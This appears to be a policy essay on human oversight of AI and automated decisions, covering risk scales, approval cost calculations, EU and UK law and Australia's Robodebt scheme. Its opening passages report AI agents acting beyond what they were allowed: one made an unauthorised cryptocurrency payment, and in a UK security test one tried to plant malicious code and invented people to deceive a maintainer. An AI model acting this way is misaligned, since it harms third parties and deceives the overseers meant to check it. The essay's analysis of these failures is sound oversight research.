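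A spending limit like the payroll ceiling would have helped with the cryptocurrency payment only if it applied to every payment the model could make. A cap on the budget that the testers provided would not have covered money from elsewhere. The model's written reasoning described the funds as "effectively abandoned", which suggests that a general instruction not to steal might not have stopped the payment either. Requiring a person to approve every payment would have stopped it, provided the model had no other way to pay.

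Oversight after the fact was weaker because problems were discovered late. OpenAI found the wallet payment in September, more than two months after it happened. It told the Australian agency responsible for the portal about the Medicare case on 10 September, twelve weeks after the event. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said this had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). A review this late can improve the next system, but the people affected get no warning in time to act on it.

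### The UK institute's test and the human reviewer

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, asked agents to break into simulated networks and retrieve a piece of data. OpenAI, which made one of the models, says the instructions identified the networks agents could attack and named several off-limits systems. AISI allowed internet access so that agents could download tools.

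AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Claude Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

Clearer instructions might have prevented some of this. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the rules, and nobody had told the agents not to deceive people. But agents also overstepped in some runs where they had everything they needed. Letting the agents connect only to the sites that supplied the tools would have been a more dependable safeguard, and AISI is now building tighter network controls.

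AISI's staff were not watching the runs live. The behaviour began on 25 July. General security monitoring detected unusual traffic on 28 July, and AISI stopped all the runs within an hour. It says monitoring designed for the test could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner.

The maintainer who stopped the most serious attempt was reviewing a proposed change to a familiar project, not supervising an AI system. The change could not take effect without approval, so the maintainer was what Baum and Laux call a gate, and had knowledge that did not depend on the agent's account. Reviewing one change is much easier than following an agent through hours of work, which supports putting people at the point where an action would affect others. But the need for approval also gave the agent a reason to deceive the maintainer. AISI warns that in several cases the margin was narrow, and that harm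 was prevented by human vigilance rather than by a technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent.

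## How is the criticality of an application measured, and how does it set the oversight?

People can check only some of what an AI system does, so an organisation has to choose which actions to check. Most methods start from criticality, which is how much harm an application could do, judged by the harm's severity, likelihood and reversibility. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2026) applies this idea to automated decisions, asking for formal, robust and fail-safe oversight where a system is likely to put people's rights at high risk and accepting lighter arrangements elsewhere.

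Following this advice requires deciding how high a given risk is and what "lighter" means. Official bodies in Canada, Germany and Singapore have each developed a scheme for this, and the schemes differ in the factors they count and in what they require of the most critical systems.

### Canada's points system

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* applies to federal departments that use software to make or support administrative decisions, those that affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive covers a system that recommends approving or denying a benefit, even if an officer makes the final decision. It does not cover clerical work, such as checking that an applicant has filled in every mandatory field.

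Before a department puts such a system into use, it must publish an assessment that places the system at one of four levels.

| Level | Usual effects of a decision | Share of maximum score | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or no impact, reversible and brief | 0–25% | The system may decide alone |
| II | Moderate, likely reversible and short-term | 26–50% | The system may decide alone |
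| III | High, hard to reverse and ongoing | 51–75% | A person makes the final decision |
| IV | Very high, irreversible and perpetual | 76–100% | A person makes the final decision |

The last column follows the directive's 2023 text. In November 2024, the government proposed a revision that kept the same division and described the human role more fully. In the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), people at levels I and II help with quality assurance and can override the system, while people at levels III and IV review its output for accuracy and appropriateness. The government amended the directive on 24 June 2025, and its *Progress on AI in government* describes the changes as strengthening senior accountability, testing and monitoring. The government's current guide to the assessment still uses four levels and ties the extent of human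 involvement to them.

At levels III and IV, a person makes every final decision and is, in Baum and Laux's terms, a gate. At level IV, Canada adds scrutiny of the system as a whole. Under the 2023 text, the Treasury Board authorises the system instead of the department's most senior official, and the minimum number of expert reviewers rises from one to two.

The level comes from a questionnaire described in the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. The questionnaire has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points. Questions about the system's impact, including how long its effects last and whether they are reversible, are worth up to 52 points, and questions about data up to 55. The rest concern the project, the system, the algorithm and the type of decision.

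Because the points are added together, a simple design and clean data can offset severe and irreversible effects. A system with the worst possible answers on impact and type of decision would have 60 points, or 36% of the maximum. That puts it at level II, where it may decide alone. It would need about 25 more points from the other areas to reach level III. A real system would get some of them, because software that decides about people normally uses personal data.

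Departments can also lower their risk score by 15% if they earn at least 80% of the points available for mitigation, for example by consulting people, keeping audit trails and providing a way to appeal. A system with 90 points, or 53% of the maximum, is at level III. The deduction brings it down to 76.5 points, or 45%, which is level II. Good safeguards can therefore remove the need for a human decision in borderline cases. This fits the view of the EU's High-Level Expert Group that testing and governance can partly make up for weaker oversight, but someone who believes that people are owed a human decision would not accept safeguards as a substitute.

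### Germany's pyramid and Singapore's two schemes

In 2019, the German Data Ethics Commission, which advised the federal government, proposed a five-level pyramid that ranks systems by the likelihood and severity of harm. Systems at the bottom face no special rules. At the second level, the state can demand transparency, a published risk assessment and checks after the fact. At the third, it can also require approval before anyone uses the system. At the fourth, a public authority can also monitor the system at all times through a live interface. Systems at the fifth level are completely or partially banned.

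The fourth level is a form of continuous supervision by a regulator rather than by an employee of the company that uses the system. The pyramid mainly determines how closely the state watches, so a company still has to work out what its own staff should do.

The second edition of Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework, published in 2020, plots the severity of harm against its probability in a four-box matrix. The result helps an organisation choose between a human in the loop, a human over the loop who can adjust the system as it runs, and a human out of the loop.

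Severe and likely harm calls for close human involvement, and minor and unlikely harm calls for little. Severe but unlikely harm and minor but likely harm are harder to compare. For example, a one-in-10,000 chance of losing a million dollars and a one-in-ten chance of losing a thousand both cost 100 dollars on average. People most want a human supervisor when harm is severe but unlikely, but that is also when an unaided supervisor is least reliable, because vigilance fades when errors are rare.

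Singapore's IMDA bases its 2026 framework for AI agents on the position that continuous human oversight of every agent workflow becomes "impractical at scale". The framework lists five factors that affect the impact of a failure and five that affect its likelihood, rather than using a matrix. Impact depends on how much error the field tolerates, the agent's access to sensitive data and to external systems, the range of actions it can take, and whether people can reverse them. Likelihood depends on the agent's autonomy, the complexity of the task and of the system, exposure to external systems, and whether an outside company supplies or runs the agent.

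Access to external systems, such as the web, lets an agent do more damage, by leaking data or overloading someone else's service. It also makes the agent more likely to go wrong, because outsiders can feed it malicious instructions. Removing that access reduces both the potential damage and the likelihood of errors, whereas giving the agent a fixed procedure to follow only makes errors less likely. Criticality therefore depends partly on design, and an organisation can lower it before deciding how much supervision to provide.

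| Scheme | What it scores | Least critical | Most critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's directive | Effects, reversibility and duration, plus data and design | System may decide alone | Person decides, and the Treasury Board authorises the system |
| German pyramid (2019) | Likelihood and severity | No special rules | Ban |
| Singapore's matrix (2020) | Severity and probability | Human out of the loop | Human in the loop |
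| Singapore's agent framework (2026) | Ten factors, with no fixed levels | Fewer approvals, backed by monitoring | Human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions |

A scale also needs to specify what the person at each level does, because sources define the names for the human role differently. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) assigns a human on the loop to low risk, a human in the loop to medium or high risk, and a human in command to sensitive or critical situations. Its example of a human in command is a researcher who approves, changes or rejects an AI system's predictions of safety risks in a clinical trial. Under the Expert Group's definitions, that researcher would be in the loop.

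### How Dayos sorted its IT requests

Dayos, a company that automates business software, applied a scale to kinds of action instead of whole systems. It replaced its own software for handling internal IT requests with an AI agent that reads each request, judges its urgency and complexity, and either resolves it or passes it to a person. Before launch, according to an IMDA case study, the company scored every type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

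| Tier | Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Low severity, fully reversible | 60% | Password resets, access requests, status inquiries | Resolves the request with the employee who made it |
| 2. Moderate severity, partly reversible | 30% | Changes to the chart of accounts, failed connections between programs | Diagnoses the problem and proposes a fix, which an engineer must approve |
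| 3. High severity, hard to reverse | 10% | New software releases, security changes, changes to permissions | Does not act |

Out of every 1,000 requests, engineers approve the agent's work on about 300 and handle about 100 themselves. The other 600 form the lowest tier, which has asynchronous oversight. They need no engineer at the time, but the agent records how it classified each request and how confident it was, and a reviewer audits a selection of these records about every two weeks.

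Dayos keeps the agent away from work at the top of the scale rather than supervising it more closely. At the top of the German pyramid, the system is not used either. Under both schemes, some work is too risky for AI even with a person watching, and a human in command must decide which work that is. Dayos plans to reconsider particular actions as safeguards improve.

The company's claim that every action in the first tier is reversible is questionable. If the agent resets a password for an impostor, an engineer can reset it again, but the impostor will still know what was in any files they read in the meantime. Asking the requester to confirm the fix would not help, because an impostor would confirm it. A reversibility score should therefore measure whether an action's effects can be reversed, rather than whether the action itself can.

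If a person cannot realistically review an action, an organisation could let the agent act alone or decide not to use it at all. Letting it act alone makes sense when the action is harmless, but when the action could cause grave harm, not using the agent is the only sensible choice. The organisation should therefore judge the possible harm first, without lowering its estimate because review is impractical, and then consider feasibility when deciding how to control the action.

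The case study reports that Dayos saved 121,000 dollars a year in licence fees, but gives no error rates. It shows that a company can use such a scale, but not that the tiers prevented harm.

### When is approval worth its cost?

Dayos assigned its tiers by judgement, but a short calculation can test whether a particular action needs approval. Suppose an AI system is about to act, and let

- p be the chance that the action is wrong,
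- d be the chance that a reviewer catches the error,
- L be the loss if nobody catches it in time,
- r be the share of that loss that people can recover later.

If the system acts alone, the average lasting loss is p × L × (1 − r). If a reviewer has to approve the action first, the loss occurs only when the reviewer misses the error, so the average falls to p × (1 − d) × L × (1 − r). The difference is the value of approval:

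p × d × L × (1 − r)

Requiring approval makes sense if this value outweighs the drawbacks of a review, including the reviewer's time, the delay, and any good actions the reviewer wrongly blocks.

The figures below are illustrative. The production change is a new release of software that a company's customers rely on.

| | Password reset | Production change |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of error (p) | 0.01 | 0.01 |
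| Chance the reviewer catches it (d) | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Loss (L) | $20 | $100,000 |
| Share recoverable later (r) | 1 | 0.1 |
| Value of approval | $0 | $720 |
| Cost of a review | $25 | $25 |

Approving the password reset wastes 25 dollars, and approving the production change gains 695. Approving the reset would still be a waste if none of the 20 dollars could be recovered, because approval would be worth only 16 cents. For the production change, if the other figures stay the same, approval is worth its cost when the possible loss is above about 3,500 dollars.

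The risk of impostors changes the answer for some password resets. Suppose one request in a thousand for an administrator's password comes from an impostor who could cause 50,000 dollars of damage, of which the company could recover a tenth. If an engineer would catch 80% of impostors, requiring approval saves an average of 36 dollars per request, which is more than it costs. If the engineer would catch only half, it saves 22.50 dollars, which is less than it costs. An automatic identity check might catch more impostors for less money.

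The same arithmetic can explain why a company might not let an agent make any production changes. When a reviewer must approve each change, one error in five still gets through, so the average lasting loss is 180 dollars per change. Engineers also make mistakes when they make changes by hand, but the loss is smaller if they do so less often than the agent and reviewer together, who let through one error in every 500 changes. Whether manual work is better overall depends on the cost of the extra labour.

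Limits set in advance can make approval less valuable. If the company first releases the change to one customer in twenty, and stops if something breaks, the possible loss might fall from 100,000 dollars to 5,000. Approval is then worth 36 dollars, only a little more than it costs. A way to undo the change quickly would raise r and make approval worth even less. For this kind of risk, defenders of the human-set objective are right that good limits can replace much of a supervisor's work.

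### Too many reviews

The calculation treats d as fixed, but reviewers become less attentive as they have more actions to approve. Suppose a company makes 10 production changes a day and takes 200 smaller actions, each of which could lose 5,000 dollars, with the same values of p and r. Considered individually, each smaller action seems to justify requiring human approval, which is worth 36 dollars and costs 25.

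| What people review | d | Net daily gain |
|---|---|---|
| Only the 10 production changes | 0.8 | $6,950 |
| All 210 actions, with no loss of attention | 0.8 | $9,150 |
| All 210 actions, with tired reviewers | 0.5 | $3,750 |

If the extra work reduces the reviewers' catch rate from 80% to 50%, the company does worse by reviewing everything. Most of the damage comes from errors the reviewers now miss in the production changes. Reviewing all 210 actions is better only if d stays above about 0.68. Whether an additional review is worthwhile therefore depends partly on how it affects every other review.

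Salgado-Criado (2025), in *Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence*, describes a similar burden in banks, where anti-money-laundering teams have to process large numbers of alerts. Handling low-priority alerts automatically can help these teams concentrate on the critical cases.

An organisation has to measure d to use the calculation well. IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers reject or change an agent's actions and how quickly they respond, since few rejections and fast responses may mean that people approve without thinking. But if only one action in a hundred is wrong, a reviewer who catches 80% of errors will correctly reject just eight actions in a thousand, so a low rejection rate may instead mean that the system works well. Planting errors, as Mitchell and colleagues recommend, would give a clearer measure of d.

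### What the calculation leaves out

The formula needs the chance of an error, which may be unknown for a new system or a rare disaster. If an error could cause an unrecoverable loss of 100 million dollars, a reviewer who catches 80% of errors is worth 80 dollars when the chance of error is one in a million and 8,000 dollars when it is one in 10,000. Ordinary testing cannot easily distinguish these two rates. When the chance of error is this uncertain, an organisation should not treat a precise-looking result as evidence that an action is safe.

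L also has to include everyone's losses. A bank that wrongly refuses a loan may lose only a little interest, while the applicant loses a home. If the bank enters only its own loss, the formula will set oversight too low.

The calculation covers only errors. Canada requires a human decision at levels III and IV whether or not the officer catches enough mistakes to justify a salary. The need for someone to answer for a decision, or a person's claim to be judged by another human, can justify human involvement even when the calculation does not.

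### Small harms in large numbers

Looking at one decision at a time can miss harm that builds up over many decisions. The managers whom Salgado-Criado interviewed said that each price matters little, but that together prices can decide a company's financial results. IMDA notes that an error can also grow as it passes through a system, as when an agent invents an inventory figure, which leads to orders for far too much or too little stock later in the process.

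Checking a system's pricing rules can be worthwhile even when approving each price is not. Suppose a shop makes a million sales a day, and a fault in its pricing system would overcharge every customer by 50 cents. No single sale would justify a 25-dollar review, but one person could check the day's pricing rules before they take effect. If the chance of a fault is 1%, the reviewer would catch 80% of faults, and the shop could refund half of the 500,000 dollars in overcharges without the check, then the check is worth 2,000 dollars.

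The organisation should therefore apply the calculation to whatever the error affects, which may be a batch, a rule or a whole day's work. It should also assess discrimination across many decisions, because a reviewer may be able to see it only in the overall pattern.

### Systems that mix trivial and grave actions

Canada assigns one level to a whole project, but a single system may send reminders and also recommend ending someone's benefits. A high level would then require unnecessary work for the reminders, and a low one would leave the benefits decision without enough scrutiny. Dayos avoids this by scoring each type of request. In another example, from Kandikatla and Radeljić, a system processes reports of non-serious side effects in clinical trials and refers a case to a person when the seriousness or cause is unclear.

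Sorting actions can introduce errors of its own, especially if the AI system does the sorting. Suppose Dayos's agent misread 1% of third-tier requests as first-tier ones. Out of 10,000 requests, about 1,000 belong in the third tier, so the agent would treat about 10 serious requests as routine. Supervising the third tier more closely would not catch these errors, because the misread requests would never reach it.

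A company can guard against this by restricting the action itself instead of relying on the label. An agent without credentials for releasing software cannot release any, however it classifies the request. Permitted actions can still be harmful in combination, a problem that Osogami raises, as do Mitchell and colleagues, so the company also has to assess what the agent could do with all its permissions together. The more varied those permissions are, the less useful it is to score each action separately. Dividing the work between agents with narrower permissions would make the scores more useful.

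### Organisations that rate their own risk

The organisation that scores a system usually wants to use it, and a lower score means less work. Canada's questionnaire makes this problem worse by telling officials to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer. A system with 90 points is at level III, but if six of those points depend on answers that officials don't know, it scores 84, just under 50%, and falls to level II. A person then no longer has to make the final decision. Giving unknown answers the highest score would be safer and would encourage departments to find the answers.

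Canada has other safeguards against underrating. Departments must complete the assessment at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes into use, publish the final results, and update the assessment when the system's function or scope changes. From level II upwards, the directive's 2023 text requires an expert review, and the changes proposed in 2024 would have the experts examine the assessment as well as the system. But a department that underrates its system as level I avoids the review, and the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* allows experts from federal, provincial or municipal government, so the reviewer may work for the same government as the department.

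A private company such as Dayos may have no outside reviewer. Lawmakers can reduce its discretion by naming critical uses, as the EU does with its high-risk category. Fixed categories are harder to manipulate than a score, but they may include harmless systems and miss dangerous new ones. A combination would work better, in which the law sets a minimum level for certain uses and the organisation's own assessment can only raise it.

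### Oversight at every level of risk

Salgado-Criado argues that even low-risk systems need oversight. Risk lies on a continuum, so any line between systems that need oversight and those that don't is hard to defend. All AI systems can also degrade, and oversight helps an organisation improve their performance as well as prevent harm. For example, a pricing system that slowly loses accuracy can ruin the company that relies on it, even if it never injures anyone.

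The evidence comes from interviews with ten managers in Spain between March and May 2023, plus a nuclear engineer and a cybersecurity specialist. Most of the managers used AI for tasks such as setting fares and forecasting demand, and only those in banking were responsible for systems that the EU's AI Act would class as high-risk. The interviews show how managers think about oversight but do not test whether more of it leads to better results, and Salgado-Criado presents the study as a source of hypotheses.

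This position conflicts less with risk-based scales than it seems to, because Salgado-Criado uses "oversight" to mean watching how the whole control system performs from outside it, with the power to change it or withdraw its authority. A person who takes part in every decision is part of that system. Baum and Laux similarly distinguish running a process from overseeing it. In the Dayos case, the engineer who approves a fix would be part of the control system, while the reviewer who audits the first tier's records comes closer to being an overseer.

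Every system can have this kind of oversight without a person following each action. It can range from a brief monthly look at the results to an independent team with the power to shut the system down. Canada's directive already works this way to some extent. It lets systems at levels I and II decide alone, but requires departments to monitor outcomes on a regular schedule at all four levels.

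## What does the law require when AI decides about people?

Canada uses a points score to determine which government systems need a human decision. The EU instead lists high-risk uses in its AI Act, which regulates how providers build systems for those uses and how deployers oversee those systems. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, also restricts important decisions made without real human involvement.

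### What overseers must be able to do

Annex III of the AI Act lists high-risk uses of AI, including uses in hiring, credit, public benefits and policing. For example, a system that ranks job applicants is high-risk, but one that pays suppliers' invoices is not.

Article 14, whose current text is on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them "during the period in which they are in use". The oversight must be commensurate with the system's risks, its autonomy and the context. Providers can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversee the system must be able to:

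- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and malfunctions,
- remain aware of automation bias,
- interpret the output correctly,
- decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output,
- intervene while it is running, or bring it to a safe stop.

A loan officer at a bank might need to know that a credit-scoring system is unreliable for people who have recently moved to the country, and would need the power to lend to someone it scored badly. These abilities cover much of what Sterz and colleagues think effective oversight requires. But awareness of automation bias may not prevent it, since professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment followed a discriminatory system despite a warning. Article 14 also includes nothing about the overseer's incentives. A bank that pays its loan officers by the number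 of files they close could give them every ability the article lists and still get careless reviews.

The rules are stricter for remote biometric identification, which identifies people at a distance, for example by comparing faces in camera footage with a database. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately confirmed it. If each of them catches 80% of false matches and their errors are independent, both will miss only 4%. They will miss more if the same resemblance fools both. A draft European standard on human oversight, which the German standards body DIN lists as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), therefore includes a clause on keeping the reviewers independent.

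EU or national law can waive the two-person check in policing, migration, border control and asylum on the grounds that it is disproportionate. A false match in these fields can lead to an arrest or a deportation. When police search recordings after the event, they still may not base a decision that harms someone's legal position solely on the system's output.

Article 26 of the EU AI Act, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, sets out the deployer's duties. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If they have reason to think that following those instructions could create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must stop using the system and inform the provider and the authorities. They must also tell people when a high-risk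 system makes or helps to make decisions about them.

### Does the EU require continuous supervision?

Someone who favours continuous supervision can point to the phrase "during the period in which they are in use". Overseers must be able to detect anomalies and stop the system, and deployers must monitor its operation. These provisions seem to require someone to watch whenever the system runs, because a person has to be there to stop it.

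On the other reading, Article 14 requires the capacity for oversight, because it says that people "can" oversee the system and are "enabled" to step in. It also makes the amount of oversight depend on the risk and the context, and Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own staff. The legislators required people to confirm an output before anyone acts on it, but only for biometric matches.

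The second reading fits the text better, although the capacity to intervene is not enough on its own. People must be able to intervene for as long as the system is in use, and the deployer must appoint them and monitor the system. The law does not require them to approve or watch every action. Article 14 requires what Baum and Laux call a switch, and it requires what they call a gate only for biometric matches.

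For some systems, commensurate oversight may still mean continuous supervision. A bank could have a loan officer look at refusals close to the cut-off score and check a sample of the rest, because the bank can reconsider a refusal. A system that ranks emergency calls, which is also on the high-risk list, may need someone on duty throughout, because someone can die within minutes if a call is ranked wrongly.

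The draft standard also treats continuous monitoring as one option among several, with separate categories for retrospective review and intervention triggered by an alert. It has a clause on cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible. However, only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, and the duties do not apply yet.

### New dates, draft guidelines and a missing standard

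The high-risk rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 to the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in products that already need safety certification. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*. It postponed the first date, which applies to most systems that decide about people, to 2 December 2027, and the second to 2 August 2028. Systems that were on the market before a cut-off date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such changes.

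Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), providers cannot avoid these duties by adding a human reviewer. A system is high-risk because of its intended purpose, which a reviewer does not change. If adding a reviewer took a system out of the high-risk category, the provider would no longer have to make sure that the reviewer could do the job.

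The Act exempts some systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that perform a narrow procedural task, prepare for an assessment or improve work that a person has already finished. The exemption never covers profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate someone. Human involvement can help a provider show that a task is minor. A program that puts CVs into a common format might qualify, but one that ranks the applicants would not, even if a recruiter reads the ranking carefully. Splitting the ranking between several AI agents would not exempt it, because the draft treats components that together serve a high-risk purpose as one system.

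The guidelines are not binding and not yet final. The Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026, more than three months later than expected, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*. The consultation closed on 23 July, and the Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* page still describes the text as a draft. Secure Privacy, a compliance company, reports that the Commission intends to adopt the final version by the end of 2026.

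The standard on human oversight is not finished either. In December 2025, a guide from Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), still listed oversight under a planned standard, prEN 18229-1. By May 2026, that planned standard, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), covered only logging a system's activity. Oversight is now in a third part, prEN 18229-3, which was open for public comment until 7 October. As of that month, European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its researchers keep up to date, listed one published standard for high-risk systems, on quality management.

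The delay matters because the law presumes that a provider who follows an officially published standard complies with the duty it covers. Without such a standard, each provider has to work out what "commensurate" oversight means and defend its answer to the authorities.

### When does a score count as a decision?

The GDPR, which has applied since 2018, already protects people whom Article 14 does not yet cover. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Such decisions can include refusing someone a loan or a job, but not recommending a film.

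An organisation may automate such a decision only if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Tighter limits apply to using sensitive data, such as health data.

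Under 2018 guidelines from European data protection authorities, a decision can still count as "solely" automated if an employee just signs off whatever the computer produces. The guidelines require meaningful involvement by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. A harder case arises when one company calculates a score and another acts on it.

The Court of Justice decided such a case on 7 December 2023 (C-634/21). A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA about the data behind the score and demanded that it delete entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA explained in general terms how it calculates scores, but withheld the weight of each factor as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that the lenders made the decisions.

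The Court disagreed. It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low.

The Court was also concerned about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the applicant would have to ask the bank how the score was produced, which the bank generally did not know, while SCHUFA knew but would not have had to explain. The Court read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so an organisation can break it even if nobody complains.

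The ruling addresses a different question from Baum and Laux's test. A loan officer who must approve each loan is a gate. But if the officer refuses nearly everyone below a certain score, the score in practice determines the outcome. A legal test based only on whether a person took part would miss this.

The Court did not say how strong the score's influence has to be. A bank that turns down 99 of every 100 people below its cut-off is in much the same position as the lenders in the SCHUFA case, but a bank that looks at those applicants' income and savings and lends to 40 of them probably is not. Many cases could fall between these two, and a bank that wants to know which it is closer to has to track how often its staff depart from the score.

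In February 2025 the Court held (C-203/22) that people subject to such decisions are entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles actually used. The case concerned a mobile phone company in Austria that had refused a customer a contract costing about ten euros a month after an automated credit check. A company that claims trade secrets must give the information to the authority or court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to an explanation.

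The European Commission proposed a change to Article 22 in November 2025. Under a strict reading, the existing contract exception could mean that automation is never "necessary" if a person could make the same decision. The proposal would allow automation under this exception even when a person could make the decision. That would make it easier for a bank to automate loan decisions, although applicants would keep their right to human intervention.

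The change has not become law. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, found in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that the member states' first compromise text appeared to drop the changes to Article 22, and welcomed this. The member states agreed their position on the whole package on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reported the next day, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, that negotiations on the final text come next. The current Article 22 applies until those negotiations end.

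### The UK permits first and reviews later

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect in February 2026. The EU forbids fully automated decisions with significant effects unless an exception applies, while the UK now allows most of them if the organisation provides safeguards.

| | EU | UK since February 2026 |
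|---|---|---|
| Automated decision using ordinary personal data | Forbidden unless a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents | Allowed in most cases, with safeguards |
| Automated decision using sensitive data | Explicit consent, or a law serving a substantial public interest | Explicit consent, or a contract or law combined with a substantial public interest |
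| When a decision counts as automated | When it is based "solely" on automated processing | When there is no meaningful human involvement |
| Safeguards | Human intervention, a chance to give one's view, a way to contest the decision | The same, plus information about the decision |

In the EU, an employer that wants software to reject job applicants without human involvement would normally need the applicants' explicit consent or have to show that a contract makes the automation necessary. In the UK, the employer can rely on its legitimate interest in filling the post efficiently, provided it uses no sensitive data. It must tell applicants about the decision and let them ask for a human to review it.

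The UK's wording is clearer than the EU's in one way, because the statute itself requires human involvement to be meaningful. Anyone assessing whether it is meaningful must consider how far profiling produced the decision, so a British court could reach a result like the one in SCHUFA, although that ruling does not bind it. But ministers can set by regulation what counts as meaningful involvement, so a future government could lower the standard without a new act of Parliament.

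The reform mainly moves human review from before the decision to after it, and limits it to people who object. This saves reviewers' time, since most people may have nothing to object to. It works badly when the system makes mistakes about people who don't understand the decision or can't prove it wrong. Australia relied on hundreds of thousands of social security recipients to correct its calculations in this way.

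### How Robodebt calculated debts

Robodebt is the popular name for a scheme the Australian government ran from 2015 to recover overpaid benefits. It used no machine learning and produced the debts with the same short calculation throughout.

In Australia, people's benefits depend on what they earn each fortnight. Recipients reported their earnings every fortnight, and the tax office separately held the yearly totals that employers reported. The scheme divided a person's earnings from an employer by the number of fortnights in the period of employment, which was often recorded as a full year, and compared the average with what the person had reported. If the average was higher, the scheme treated the difference as undeclared income and calculated a debt.

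Averaging gives the right answer only for people who earn the same amount every fortnight. Someone might earn 1,000 dollars a fortnight for half a year, then lose the job, claim benefits for the other 13 fortnights and correctly report no earnings. Averaged over the year's 26 fortnights, their 13,000 dollars of income becomes 500 dollars a fortnight. If, to simplify the real rules, recipients lose 50 cents of benefit for every dollar they earn above 100 dollars a fortnight, the calculation would find that this person was overpaid 200 dollars in each of 13 fortnights and owed 2,600 dollars, when they actually owed nothing. People with irregular work were most exposed to this error, and they are also especially likely to need benefits for part of a year.

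Officials had compared tax records with reported earnings for years before Robodebt, but they treated a mismatch as a reason to investigate and asked the person or employer for payslips. This took so much work that they handled only about 20,000 cases a year. Once the scheme moved online in 2016, the department sent about 20,000 notices a week.

It could do so because staff no longer did most of the investigating. A letter told recipients to confirm or correct their earnings on a website, sometimes from several years earlier. If they did not reply, or could not find their old payslips, the system used the average. The department also stopped routinely asking employers for the records, although it had the legal power to do so. People who had done nothing wrong therefore had to disprove a debt that the government had not established.

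### The figures and the findings

When the Federal Court approved a settlement with the victims in 2021, Justice Bernard Murphy found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least 1.76 billion Australian dollars from about 433,000 people, or roughly 4,000 dollars each. The government had collected about 751 million dollars from about 381,000 of them.

In November 2019, in a case brought by a recipient named Deanna Amato, the government conceded that an average could not establish that she owed the money. A few days earlier, it had stopped raising debts based on averaging alone, and in 2020 it announced refunds. In September 2025, after a further legal challenge, it agreed to pay another 475 million dollars in compensation.

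A royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported in July 2023. Catherine Holmes, the former chief justice of Queensland who led it, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had died by suicide after the government pursued them for debts, a kind of harm that a refund cannot reverse.

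The commission also found that officials had known of the legal problem from the beginning. Lawyers at the Department of Social Services had advised in 2014 that averaging did not fit the legislation. The proposal sent to ministers mentioned neither averaging nor any need to change the law. From March 2017, Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals, ruled in several cases that an average did not prove a debt. An appeal would have led to a more authoritative ruling, but the department did not appeal and continued to use the method on everyone else.

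### Individual review or a lawful objective?

Robodebt went wrong partly because a computer replaced human judgement. An official who asked for payslips, as officials used to, would have seen that the person in the example had no job in the second half of the year. Such a review would have prevented most of the false debts because it supplied the evidence the law required.

But human review would not have prevented the unlawful debts if the reviewer had to accept the average. An official checking the example would have confirmed that 13,000 divided by 26 is 500 and approved the debt. In the scheme's first year, before the online system, staff worked through the cases and applied averaging by hand, and the debts based on it were just as unlawful.

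The scheme had a legitimate objective, which was to recover money that people had wrongly received. It mainly lacked a lawful rule for deciding who had received too much. With such a rule, it could have automated much of the work. Software could have used the tax records to select cases, and calculated debts from actual fortnightly pay once someone had obtained the figures. The scheme should not have raised a debt where no pay figures existed.

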